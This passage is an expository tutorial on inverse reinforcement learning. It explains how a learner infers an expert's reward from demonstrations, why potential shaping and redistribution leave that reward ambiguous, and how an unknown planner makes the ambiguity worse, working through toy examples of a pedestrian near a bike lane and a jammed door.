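# What an inverse reinforcement learner can infer when the expert's internal structure is hidden

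## The inference problem, and what learner and expert share

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a score for each step of a task, and a machine searches for behaviour that maximises the total. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. Researchers use it to study animals, to train robots on tasks whose goals are hard to write down, and to find out what people want. The observed agent is called the expert, even if it is not especially good at the task, and the system that infers the reward is called the learner.

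Behaviour rarely has only one explanation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in the bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. They might want a bicycle to hit them, but more probably they have not noticed the lane or do not know what its markings mean. The person would stand in the same place either way. A learner that assumes everyone understands the street can only conclude that the person wants to be hit, which hardly anyone does.

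### A street in six squares

A grid of six squares is enough to state the problem exactly. A pedestrian starts at the bottom left and wants coffee from the café at the bottom right. A bike lane lies between them, and the top row is pavement.

```
pavement    pavement    pavement
start       bike lane   café
```

The states are the situations the expert can be in, which here are the six squares and one more for lying in the road after a collision. The actions are the moves open in each state, here a step to a neighbouring square. The dynamics, written $T(s' \mid s,a)$, give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Every step is certain to succeed except a step into the bike lane, where a bicycle knocks the pedestrian down one time in five. The walk ends with a collision or at the café.

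A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to each step. Let reaching the café be worth 10, a collision $x$, and everything else 0. Many papers let the reward depend only on the state, or on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging over the next state loses nothing while the dynamics stay fixed, but that the short form and the long form can come apart once the dynamics change. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward with each step of delay, so that a whole walk is worth

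$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and its value in a state is the average of $G$ over the walks that follow from there. It helps to have a symbol for the value of taking one particular action now and acting as well as possible ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

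Together these pieces make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task with several steps. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the states the expert visited and the actions it took.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the pedestrian compares the values of two routes. The route around on the pavement takes four steps and is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. The direct route through the lane is worth $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 7.2$ for the coffee, plus $0.2x$ for the chance of a collision. If $x = -50$, the direct route is worth $-2.8$, so the pedestrian goes around. The direct route is best only if $x$ is at least 0.45, which means that the pedestrian likes collisions. But a pedestrian who mistakes the lane for more pavement sees a safe two-step walk worth 9, and goes straight across whatever the value of $x$.

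### Running the problem backwards

In control theory, Kalman studied an inverse problem for linear systems with quadratic costs as early as 1964. In machine learning, the question dates from Russell's (1998) conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Russell posed the problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

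Ng and Russell gave the problem its usual form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the task is to extract the reward from optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They treated an easy case, in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy, and a more realistic one, in which it has only a finite set of demonstrations. This version does not explicitly include the sensory inputs from Russell's earlier formulation. The learner records the state of the Markov decision process, and the usual reading is that the expert saw the same state.

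Ng and Russell found that even when the learner knows the expert's whole policy, a large set of rewards makes that policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, since it makes all behaviour equally good, and potential shaping generates many more. Ng and Russell chose among these rewards with a heuristic, preferring those under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

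Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2007 that the learner should keep all the candidates and weigh them. Writing $D$ for the demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The prior $P(R)$ is the learner's belief about rewards before it sees any behaviour. It might favour rewards that are zero in most states or, for a task with a goal, rewards that are low nearly everywhere and high in a few places. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb implies a similar prior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the expert is optimal and its policy is fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours values near zero.

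The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ is the probability that an expert with reward $R$ would have produced these demonstrations. If the expert's policy does not change over time and depends only on the current state, the steps multiply:

$$P(D \mid R) \propto \prod_{t} \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The transition probabilities drop out because, with known dynamics, they are the same for every candidate reward. This leaves $\pi_R$, the policy the expert would follow if $R$ were its reward. The demonstrations don't provide this policy, so the learner needs a rule that turns any reward into a policy. This rule is its behavioural model, a guess at the expert's planner, which is the procedure the expert actually uses to get from reward to action. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes the behavioural model in the problem's definition because,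 without it, there is no relationship between reward and policy for an algorithm to invert.

### Three behavioural models

Most algorithms use one of three models. The oldest takes the expert to be optimal, so that in each state it chooses only among the actions of highest value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

Ng and Russell used this model. It is brittle because one suboptimal step under $R$ gives $R$ a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence can change that. After a single step into the bike lane, a learner using this model must rule out every reward with $x$ below 0.45.

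Boltzmann rationality, the model in Ramachandran and Amir's paper, leaves room for slips:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}.$$

The expert has some chance of choosing any action, and is more likely to choose better ones. The positive number $\beta$ sets how reliably it does so. When $\beta$ is very large, the expert almost always takes the best action, and when $\beta$ is near zero, it chooses almost at random.

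The value of $\beta$ strongly affects what the learner infers from the same record and prior. Suppose the learner starts out 99 per cent sure that $x = -50$ and gives the remaining 1 per cent to $x = 5$, which would mean the pedestrian mildly likes collisions. It then sees the pedestrian take one step, into the lane. With $\beta = 1$, that step has probability 0.71 if $x = 5$ and about 0.00004 if $x = -50$, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of $x = 5$ from 1 per cent to 99.4 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the step has probabilities 0.52 and 0.27, and the probability of $x = 5$ rises only to 2 per cent. Neither calculation allows for a pedestrian who has not noticed the lane.

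Ramachandran and Amir tested their learner on imperfect experts. One simulated expert had stopped learning shortly before it reached the best policy, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. On random tasks of 10 to 1,000 states, their method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's, and the policies it produced lost less value. But both experts were nearly optimal in the true task, so the result is weak evidence about learning from an expert who is confidently wrong.

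Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart developed around 2010, changes what the expert is after. Here the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big)\right], \qquad H(p) = \sum_a p_a \log \frac{1}{p_a}.$$

The entropy $H$ of a set of action probabilities $p_a$ is zero when the expert is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha > 0$ sets how much it counts. Exactly one policy maximises this sum. It has the Boltzmann form with $\beta = 1/\alpha$, but a different quantity stands in place of $Q^*$:

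$$Q_\alpha(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_\alpha(s',a')/\alpha\right)\Big].$$

The smooth log-sum has replaced the maximum, so a maximum-entropy expert takes its own later randomness into account when it values an action. A Boltzmann-rational expert may choose a suboptimal action at any step, but it values each action as though it would act optimally from then on. Skalse and Abate find the maximum-entropy expert plausible as a model of limited rationality, since a traveller who sometimes misses connections may well prefer a slow direct train to a faster route with changes. However, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy.

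Economists had reached nearly the same model, called dynamic discrete choice, notably in Rust's 1987 work. In their model, a person always takes the best action, but only that person can see part of each payoff. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these private payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, and $\alpha = 1$, the two models produce the same policy from the same reward, so no one can tell from a record of states and actions which model produced it.

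None of the three describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate cite observable differences between human demonstrations and demonstrations generated from the standard assumptions. They expect some misspecification, meaning a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the truth about the expert, to remain in all but very narrow domains.

### Why not copy the policy?

A learner that only has to behave like the expert does not need to infer the reward. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations, using states as inputs and actions as labels. It does not assume that the expert acts well, so a wrong behavioural model cannot affect it.

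A cloned policy can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the pedestrian always goes round the bike lane because they dislike collisions, and the council then moves the lane to the middle of the top row. The cloned policy still goes up and to the right, which now leads into the bicycles. A learner that knows the reward and the new dynamics recomputes the values and crosses along the bottom. In an example from Rane and colleagues, a learner that has inferred at home that someone dislikes spinach can predict what they will avoid in a restaurant it has never seen. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that a reward can be transferred from one agent to another, and remains useful when the second agent's task contains some extra states.

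Inverse reinforcement learning can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. This gain shows that the reward was useful for recommending routes, but it does not prove that the travellers had that reward.

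That gap may not matter for imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature counts, which are the expected discounted number of times each feature occurs. In the street example, the features are reaching the café and having a collision. Going through the lane has counts of 0.72 and 0.2, so its value is $10 \times 0.72 + 0.2x$. Any policy with the same counts has the same value whatever the weights are, so a learner can do exactly as well as the expert by matching its feature counts, without learning the weights.

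Someone who wants to know what the pedestrian cares about learns much less from this. Skalse and Abate say that when the aim is to understand an agent's preferences, the inferred reward has to match the agent's real aims, and good imitation is not enough. A wrong reward can also make the learner behave badly. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner minimises its expected loss by following the best policy for the average reward under its posterior. For the learner that set $\beta = 1$ and saw one step into the lane, the average value of a collision is about 4.7, so under this policy it would walk into the lane itself.

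### Who has what

The table sets out the usual division. "Assumes" means that the learner's method fixes the item in advance, often without mentioning it.

| Item | In the street | The learner | The expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | The squares, the possible moves, where a walk ends | Has it | Has it, but may overlook parts |
| True dynamics | One collision in five entries to the lane | Usually has them, or estimates them from records | May be wrong about them |
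| Demonstrations | The recorded walks | Has them, in limited number | Produces them |
| Reward | 10 for coffee, $x$ for a collision | Lacks it, and wants to infer it | Acts on it |
| Planner | How the pedestrian gets from these numbers to a step | Assumes one of the models above | Uses it, perhaps without being able to describe it |
| Internal model | The chance of a collision the pedestrian believes in | Assumes that it equals the true dynamics | Acts on it, unaware of its errors |
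| Discount factor | 0.9 | Usually assumes a value | Acts on it |
| Construal | A simplified street with no bike lane in it | Lacks it, and assumes planning on the full task | Plans with it, and does not attend to what it omits |
| Hidden context | A bicycle bell that the camera did not pick up | Lacks it | Has it |
| Memory | A near miss the day before | Lacks it, and assumes that only the current state matters | Has it |
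| Subgoals | "First get to the corner, then look for the café" | Lacks them, and assumes a single reward throughout | Has them |

Reward and planner appear as separate rows, though the demonstrations only ever show the two working together as a planner-reward pair.

The "assumes" entries affect what the learner infers more than their modest place in most papers suggests. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and note that researchers often treat the discount factor as known. In the street example, a learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ and an optimal expert concludes from a step into the lane that $x$ is at least 0.45. If the pedestrian's discount factor is really 0.5, the way round is worth only 1.25 and the direct way $4 + 0.2x$, so the same step is optimal for any $x$ above $-13.75$, even for a pedestrian who strongly dislikes collisions.

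It also matters who lacks the information. The bell is hidden only from the learner. A pedestrian who crosses when it is quiet and waits when it rings follows a definite rule, but on the camera's record they sometimes cross and sometimes wait in what looks like the same situation. Rawat and Rust explain the apparent randomness of human choices in this way. The standard models can treat this randomness as noise as long as the private information is independent from one step to the next, given what the learner records. Rawat and Rust describe this condition as restrictive.

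Neither the pedestrian nor the learner can see a bicycle hidden behind a parked van. It cannot influence the pedestrian's step, and the dynamics already include it in the one chance in five. Inference is harder if the unseen fact persists. Suppose there is a cycle race in town and neither party knows. The pedestrian sees bicycle after bicycle and gradually becomes more careful, but the learner cannot see this growing suspicion, although both started out equally ignorant. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) studies a task of this type, in which simulated agents catch fireflies in virtual reality while some of the relevant variables stay latent.

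In the bike lane example, the learner knows about the lane but the expert, a pedestrian, does not. The learner will therefore misinterpret the pedestrian's steps if it assumes they were planned with its own, more accurate map. Rane and colleagues replace the true dynamics in the likelihood with the simplified dynamics the expert plans with, and test this in a maze study with a bakery that some walkers think they cannot reach. For a pedestrian who sees only pavement, a step to the right has a probability of 0.85 at $\beta = 1$ whatever a collision is worth, so the step carries no information about $x$. A learner that keeps the true dynamics in its likelihood multiplies the odds that the pedestrian likes collisions by about 17,000 each time it observes that step.

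## What stays ambiguous when only the reward is hidden

Suppose the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the expert's planner, and has enough data to determine the exact probability of every action in every state. Many rewards are still consistent with the expert's behavior. Some of them lead to the same decisions as the true reward wherever the learner uses them, but others lead to different decisions once the task changes.

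### What action probabilities reveal

Take the maximum-entropy expert, whose behaviour many papers call soft-optimal. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for an action, averaged over the states it may lead to, and let

$$V_\alpha(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

be the smooth log-sum that serves as the value of a state. The expert's policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q_\alpha(s,a) - V_\alpha(s)}{\alpha}\right).$$

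Taking logarithms for two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state, and subtracting, removes $V_\alpha$:

$$\alpha\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s)\right] = Q_\alpha(s,a) - Q_\alpha(s,b).$$

So the probabilities show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state is. Someone who orders coffee rather than tea shows which drink they prefer, but not whether they like the café. Their earlier decision to walk there is some evidence about that, but it also depends on the walk and everything that followed from it. Kang's general point is that behaviour does not show how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what it leads to.

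To get back to rewards, recall that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V_\alpha(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\alpha(s').$$

The learner knows the first term on the right but cannot determine $V_\alpha$, because any function $W$ of the state could take its place. Let $r_W$ be the reward that the formula gives when $W$ replaces $V_\alpha$. The action values $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + W(s)$ then satisfy the expert's equation for $r_W$, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1 and the smooth log-sum of these values is therefore $W(s)$. That equation has only one solution, so an expert with reward $r_W$ follows exactly the observed policy.

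Two rewards built in this way, from functions $W$ and $W'$, differ in a particular pattern. With $h = W - W'$,

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s).$$

This is potential shaping, and $h$ is the potential. It adds $\gamma h(s')$ to the reward for the state the expert moves to and subtracts $h(s)$ for the state it leaves. Conversely, two rewards that produce the same soft-optimal policy must differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who stated it for maximum-entropy experts in 2021.

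### Ten missing numbers

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A task with 10 states and 3 actions has 30 rewards $r(s,a)$. The policy has 30 probabilities, but the three in each state must sum to 1, so only 20 are free. The difference of 10 corresponds to one value of $h$ for each state.

One of the ten directions in this shortfall is harmless. If $h$ equals 10 in every state and $\gamma = 0.9$, shaping lowers every reward by 1. Every policy then loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The other nine directions change rewards by amounts that vary across states and actions.

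More demonstrations cannot resolve the remaining ambiguity, because the learner already knows the exact policy. Two rewards that differ by shaping give every demonstration the same likelihood, so a Bayesian learner's odds between them never change from the prior. Economists resolve the ambiguity by assuming the reward of one action in each state, and demonstrations from a second environment can also help.

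A better algorithm does not resolve this ambiguity by itself. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a simulated policy. The classifier has one component meant to represent the reward and another meant to represent the potential. Kang shows that when the two policies match exactly and each action has only one possible outcome, the classifier's score for a step is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which the learner could have computed directly from the policy. Separating that score into reward and potential requires further restrictions on the reward and the dynamics.

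Choosing $W = 0$ gives $r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the logarithm of the policy, scaled by $\alpha$, is one of the rewards that fit. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show that this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. They can therefore compare policies statistically without first deciding which reward is the true one.

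A reward that accounts for each action only as something the expert likes doing does not explain what the expert wants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such rewards myopic, because the value of every future state is zero and the expert has no need to look ahead. They prove that inverse reinforcement learning restricted to myopic rewards is equivalent to behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood.

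### The jammed door

A task with two states shows what can go wrong. In state A, "stay" gives a reward of 0.1 and keeps the expert in A. "Go" gives no reward and moves the expert to state B, where it has no more choices and receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, being in B is worth 10, so going is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Staying for one step and then going is worth $0.1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.2$.

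Shaping this reward with $h(B) = 10$ and $h(A) = 0$ gives a reward of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ for going, $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$ for each step in B, and 0.1 for staying still. The expert is now rewarded for going through the door and gets nothing for being in B. The values of the two actions are unchanged, at 9 for going and $0.1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.2$ for staying. Under either reward, a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 1$ goes 69 per cent of the time and a maximum-entropy expert with $\alpha = 1$ goes 57 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy expert goes less often because it also values its own later randomness, which narrows the gap between the two actions.

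Then the door jams, and "go" leaves the expert in A. Under the true reward, trying the door gives a reward of 0, so the best plan is to stay, which is worth $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. Under the impostor, each attempt still gives a reward of 9. A learner that has adopted the impostor will keep trying the door forever and get no true reward.

A prior that favors sparse rewards or small rewards does not identify the true reward here. The impostor and the true reward each have two non-zero entries, so a preference for rewards with many zeros does not separate them. A preference for small rewards does separate them, but it selects a third reward. Of all the rewards that differ from the true one by shaping, the one with the smallest sum of squares penalizes staying, and it also fails at the jammed door.

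| | True reward | Impostor | Smallest reward | Log of the policy ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in A | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.44 | −0.86 |
| Going | 0 | 9 | 0.04 | −0.55 |
| Each step in B | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Advantage of going while the door works | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best action once the door jams | Stay | Go | Go | Go |

The last column also illustrates the result of van der Laan and colleagues. Starting in A, always going is worth 9 under the true reward and always staying is worth 1. With the log of the policy as the reward, they are worth −0.55 and −8.55, so the difference is 8 in both cases. Once the door jams, an agent maximizing the log-policy reward does what the expert used to do most often.

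### Reward spread over outcomes

The fault lies less in shaping than in the short form of the reward. In the long form, $R(s,a,s')$, shaping adds $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ for the state the expert actually reaches, and over a whole path the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\right] = -h(s_0).$$

Every path from the same starting state loses the same amount, wherever the dynamics send the expert. In the example, the shaped reward is 9 for going and arriving in B, but $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$ for going but remaining in A. A learner with this version of the impostor would account for the jammed door and stay put. The version that failed gave a reward of 9 for the attempt because it was an average over outcomes from when the door still worked.

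Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, with the discount factor fixed, two rewards rank all policies the same way under every possible dynamics exactly when they differ only by this longer kind of potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number.

But the longer form adds an ambiguity of its own, which Skalse and Abate call $S'$-redistribution. Two rewards differ by redistribution if they have the same average for every state and action:

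$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, R_2(s,a,s').$$

Very different rewards can give the same average for the pedestrian's step into the bike lane, which has a one-in-five chance of a collision. If a collision is worth −50 and a safe step is worth 0, the average is −10. The average is also −10 if a collision is worth 30 and a safe step −20. The first pedestrian wants to avoid collisions, while the second likes them and dislikes stepping into the lane safely. Their action values agree everywhere, so every planner that works from action values makes them behave alike. If more bicycles were added until every step ended in a collision, the average would become −50 for the first pedestrian and 30 for the second, who would then step into the lane.

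The demonstrations constrain rewards even less for outcomes that never happen. While the door works, "go" never ends in A, so that outcome has zero weight in the average and its reward can be any number. The learner therefore cannot tell from the demonstrations how the expert feels about pushing a door that will not open.

In the task with 10 states and 3 actions, the longer form has 300 rewards, but the policy still supplies only 20 numbers. Of the 280 missing numbers, 270 describe how each average divides among the next states. These would stay unknown even if the expert could report its action values, because redistribution does not change those values. The report would fix the ten potentials, and with them every $r(s,a)$. Skalse and Abate note that earlier analyses missed this part of the problem because they let the reward depend only on the state, or on the state and action.

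### Why a flawless expert is less informative

Skalse and Abate work out the ambiguity for each of the three standard behavioural models. Maximum-entropy and Boltzmann-rational policies each determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. The argument for Boltzmann rationality is nearly the same as before. The log-probabilities give the action values up to one unknown number per state, and each choice of those numbers yields a reward that fits the policy.

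Neither shaping nor redistribution affects how policies compare in the original task. A learner that observes a noisy expert and has the right model of the noise can therefore infer the expert's whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

A perfectly optimal expert leaves far more open. Here the learner may choose any function $\psi$ as the value of each state, and any reward $R_2$ such that

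$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma \psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the true reward. The best actions have to reach the chosen value, and every other action may fall short of it by any amount. Skalse and Abate prove that these are exactly the rewards with the same optimal policies as the true one.

In the two-state task, an optimal expert always goes. Even if the learner is given that the reward for going is 0 and the reward in B is 1, it can infer only that the reward for staying is less than 0.9, since at 0.9 staying for ever would be worth 9, the same as going. The reward for staying could be 0.1 or minus a million. A Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 1$ stays 31 per cent of the time, so the learner can infer that the two actions differ in value by 0.8 and that the reward for staying is exactly 0.1. It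 can infer this from the expert's mistakes because this kind of expert makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely.

Rawat and Rust point out that each state usually has a single best action, so an optimal policy is typically a list of actions, one per state. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ such lists. A list gives 20 inequalities instead of 20 equations, and the inequalities do not determine the exact value of any of the 30 rewards.

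An optimal expert reveals what it would do but not how it would rank the alternatives. According to Skalse and Abate, there are always rewards with the same optimal policies but different orderings of the rest, except in a task with a single state and two actions, where knowing the better action determines the whole ordering. They expect the differences between such rewards to be large in most cases but do not calculate them. An expert that is indifferent between two actions but always takes the first also looks the same as one that prefers the first, so the learner can't even recover the full set of optimal policies unless the expert sometimes takes every optimal action.

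Noise in the expert's choices helps the learner only under two conditions. First, the expert must err often enough for the learner to measure the frequencies. With $\beta = 10$, for example, the expert in A would stay only about once in 3,000 visits. Second, the learner must be right about how the probability of a mistake relates to its size. Skalse and Abate's positive results assume that this second condition holds.

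### Which differences matter

Whether a leftover difference does any harm depends on what the learner does with the reward next.

| Difference from the true reward | Does a noisy expert reveal it? | Does an optimal expert reveal it? | When does it mislead the learner about policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward multiplied by a positive number | Only if the learner knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ | No | Never |
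| A constant added to every step, for ever | No | No | Never |
| Potential shaping of $R(s,a,s')$ | No | No | When the discount factor changes |
| Redistribution over next states | No | No | When the dynamics change |
| How far the inferior actions fall short | Yes | No | When it has to choose among inferior actions |

Scale is the mildest ambiguity. An expert with $\beta = 1$ whose actions differ in value by 0.8 behaves the same as an expert with $\beta = 2$ whose actions differ by 0.4. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner whose model is correct except for $\alpha$ or $\beta$ still infers the right ordering of policies. Scale does matter when adding one person's reward to another's, because the demonstrations do not put the two in the same units.

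In tasks that end, adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best. Adding 1 to every step forever gives each policy the same bonus, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. But adding 1 to every step only until the pedestrian reaches the café gives longer routes a larger bonus.

Shaping becomes harmful when the learner applies the reward with a different discount factor, because the terms in the sum no longer cancel. In the two-state task, a very impatient expert with $\gamma = 0.05$ would stay in A under the true reward, because B's value is heavily discounted from one step away. Under the impostor, going to B gives an immediate reward of 9, so going is best however impatient the expert is. Skalse and Abate show that, in the worst case, even a tiny change in the discount factor or the dynamics can make the inferred reward as wrong as possible.

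### Measuring the distance between rewards

Straight-line distance, calculated from entry-by-entry differences, is a poor way to compare two rewards. The true reward and the impostor are about 9 apart, although they lead to the same behaviour while the door works. A very small reward and its negative are almost no distance apart, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which first remove the differences between rewards that do not matter. One way to do this starts from an arbitrary reference policy, such as always staying in A. For each action, it subtracts the reference policy's value in the present state from the reward, adds the policy's discounted value in the next state, and averages over next states. Under the true reward, the reference policy has value 1 in A and 10 in B. The reward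 for staying then becomes $0.1 - 1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0$, the reward for going becomes $0 - 1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, and the reward for a step in B becomes $1 - 10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. Under the impostor, the reference policy has value 1 in A and 0 in B, and the same calculation gives 0, 8 and 0.

The next step divides each adjusted reward by its overall size, which removes differences in scale. A standard version of the distance is half the straight-line distance between the rescaled rewards, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The distance between the true reward and the impostor is 0.

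These distances are useful because of their connection to regret. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the value of a policy from the start of the task under rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. Suppose a learner switches from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $\pi_2$ is at least as good under $R_2$. If the true reward is $R_1$, its loss is limited:

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) \cdot d(R_1, R_2),$$

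where $U$ is a constant for the given task. Skalse and Abate also prove a bound in the other direction, which says that for some pair of policies the loss is at least a fixed fraction of the same product. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, and is zero exactly when two rewards order all policies alike.

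The distance depends on the task, however. When the door jams, B drops out of the calculation, and always staying is worth 1 under both rewards. The adjusted reward for going is now $0 - 1 + 0.9 = -0.1$ under the true reward and $9 - 1 + 0.9 = 8.9$ under the impostor. Dividing each by its size gives −1 and 1, so the distance between the two rewards rises from 0 to 1, its maximum. EPIC, an earlier distance which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, ignores the dynamics. It also limits regret, but Skalse and Abate argue that their own guarantees are much stronger.

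### Continuous states and actions

Most of these results concern tasks with finitely many states and actions, so they don't cover continuous tasks such as steering a car. More recently, van der Laan and colleagues allowed very general state spaces, with finitely many actions, and found almost the same ambiguity. In their setting, too, two rewards give the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

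Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also allow continuous actions, in tasks that last a fixed number of steps. In their setting, the potential may change from step to step and is zero after the last one. Demonstrations determine the reward up to this kind of shaping and up to changes on events of probability zero. For example, they can't determine a driver's reward for turning the wheel to one exact angle, because the chance of hitting that angle is zero. The hidden reward does not affect which events have probability zero, since a soft-optimal expert spreads probability over all available actions.

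Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then turn to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, where the weights are unknown. Some changes to the weights may amount to shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged. They prove that these changes are the flat directions of the function that the learner minimises. They also show that, if error along the flat directions is ignored, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The flat directions are the same whatever the true weights are, so someone who knows the dynamics can work out, before collecting any demonstrations, which combinations of weights cannot be learned from them.

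## When the expert's way of planning is unknown

So far the learner has known how the expert turns a reward into a policy, including any noise in that process. If the planner is hidden too, the learner has to infer both the planner and the reward from the same record, and far more of the reward becomes uncertain.

Several explanations fit the behavior of someone at a buffet who picks an apple and leaves the cake. The obvious one is that they prefer apples and choose sensibly. They would also do this if they preferred cake but always chose what they liked least, or if they took apples out of habit and did not care what they ate.

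| Planner | Reward for the apple | Reward for the cake | What a host should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 | −1 | Apple |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 1 | Cake |
| Always takes the apple | 0 | 0 | Either |

Hardly anyone would take the second explanation seriously, but the learner cannot reject it by watching more meals, because all three explanations predict the same meals.

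### Any reward fits any policy

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalizes this example. It treats a planner as a function $p$ that maps a reward to a policy. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the expert's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The learner is given the true dynamics and the whole policy, so it can already predict everything the expert will do.

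Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line: let the planner return $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. If every planner is possible, then, the policy rules out no reward at all. A Bayesian learner meets the same problem in its likelihood,

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

which has no value until the learner supplies a prior $P(p)$ over planners. The standard behavioural models supply one by giving a single planner all the probability.

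Watching the expert in tasks with different dynamics can reduce the ambiguity that potential shaping causes, but it may not help when the expert's way of planning is unknown. Someone who takes the apple at the buffet, in the shop and at a friend's house could prefer cake and choose badly each time. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's point that descriptions of what is can't settle what ought to be without a further assumption.

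### Half of the worst case

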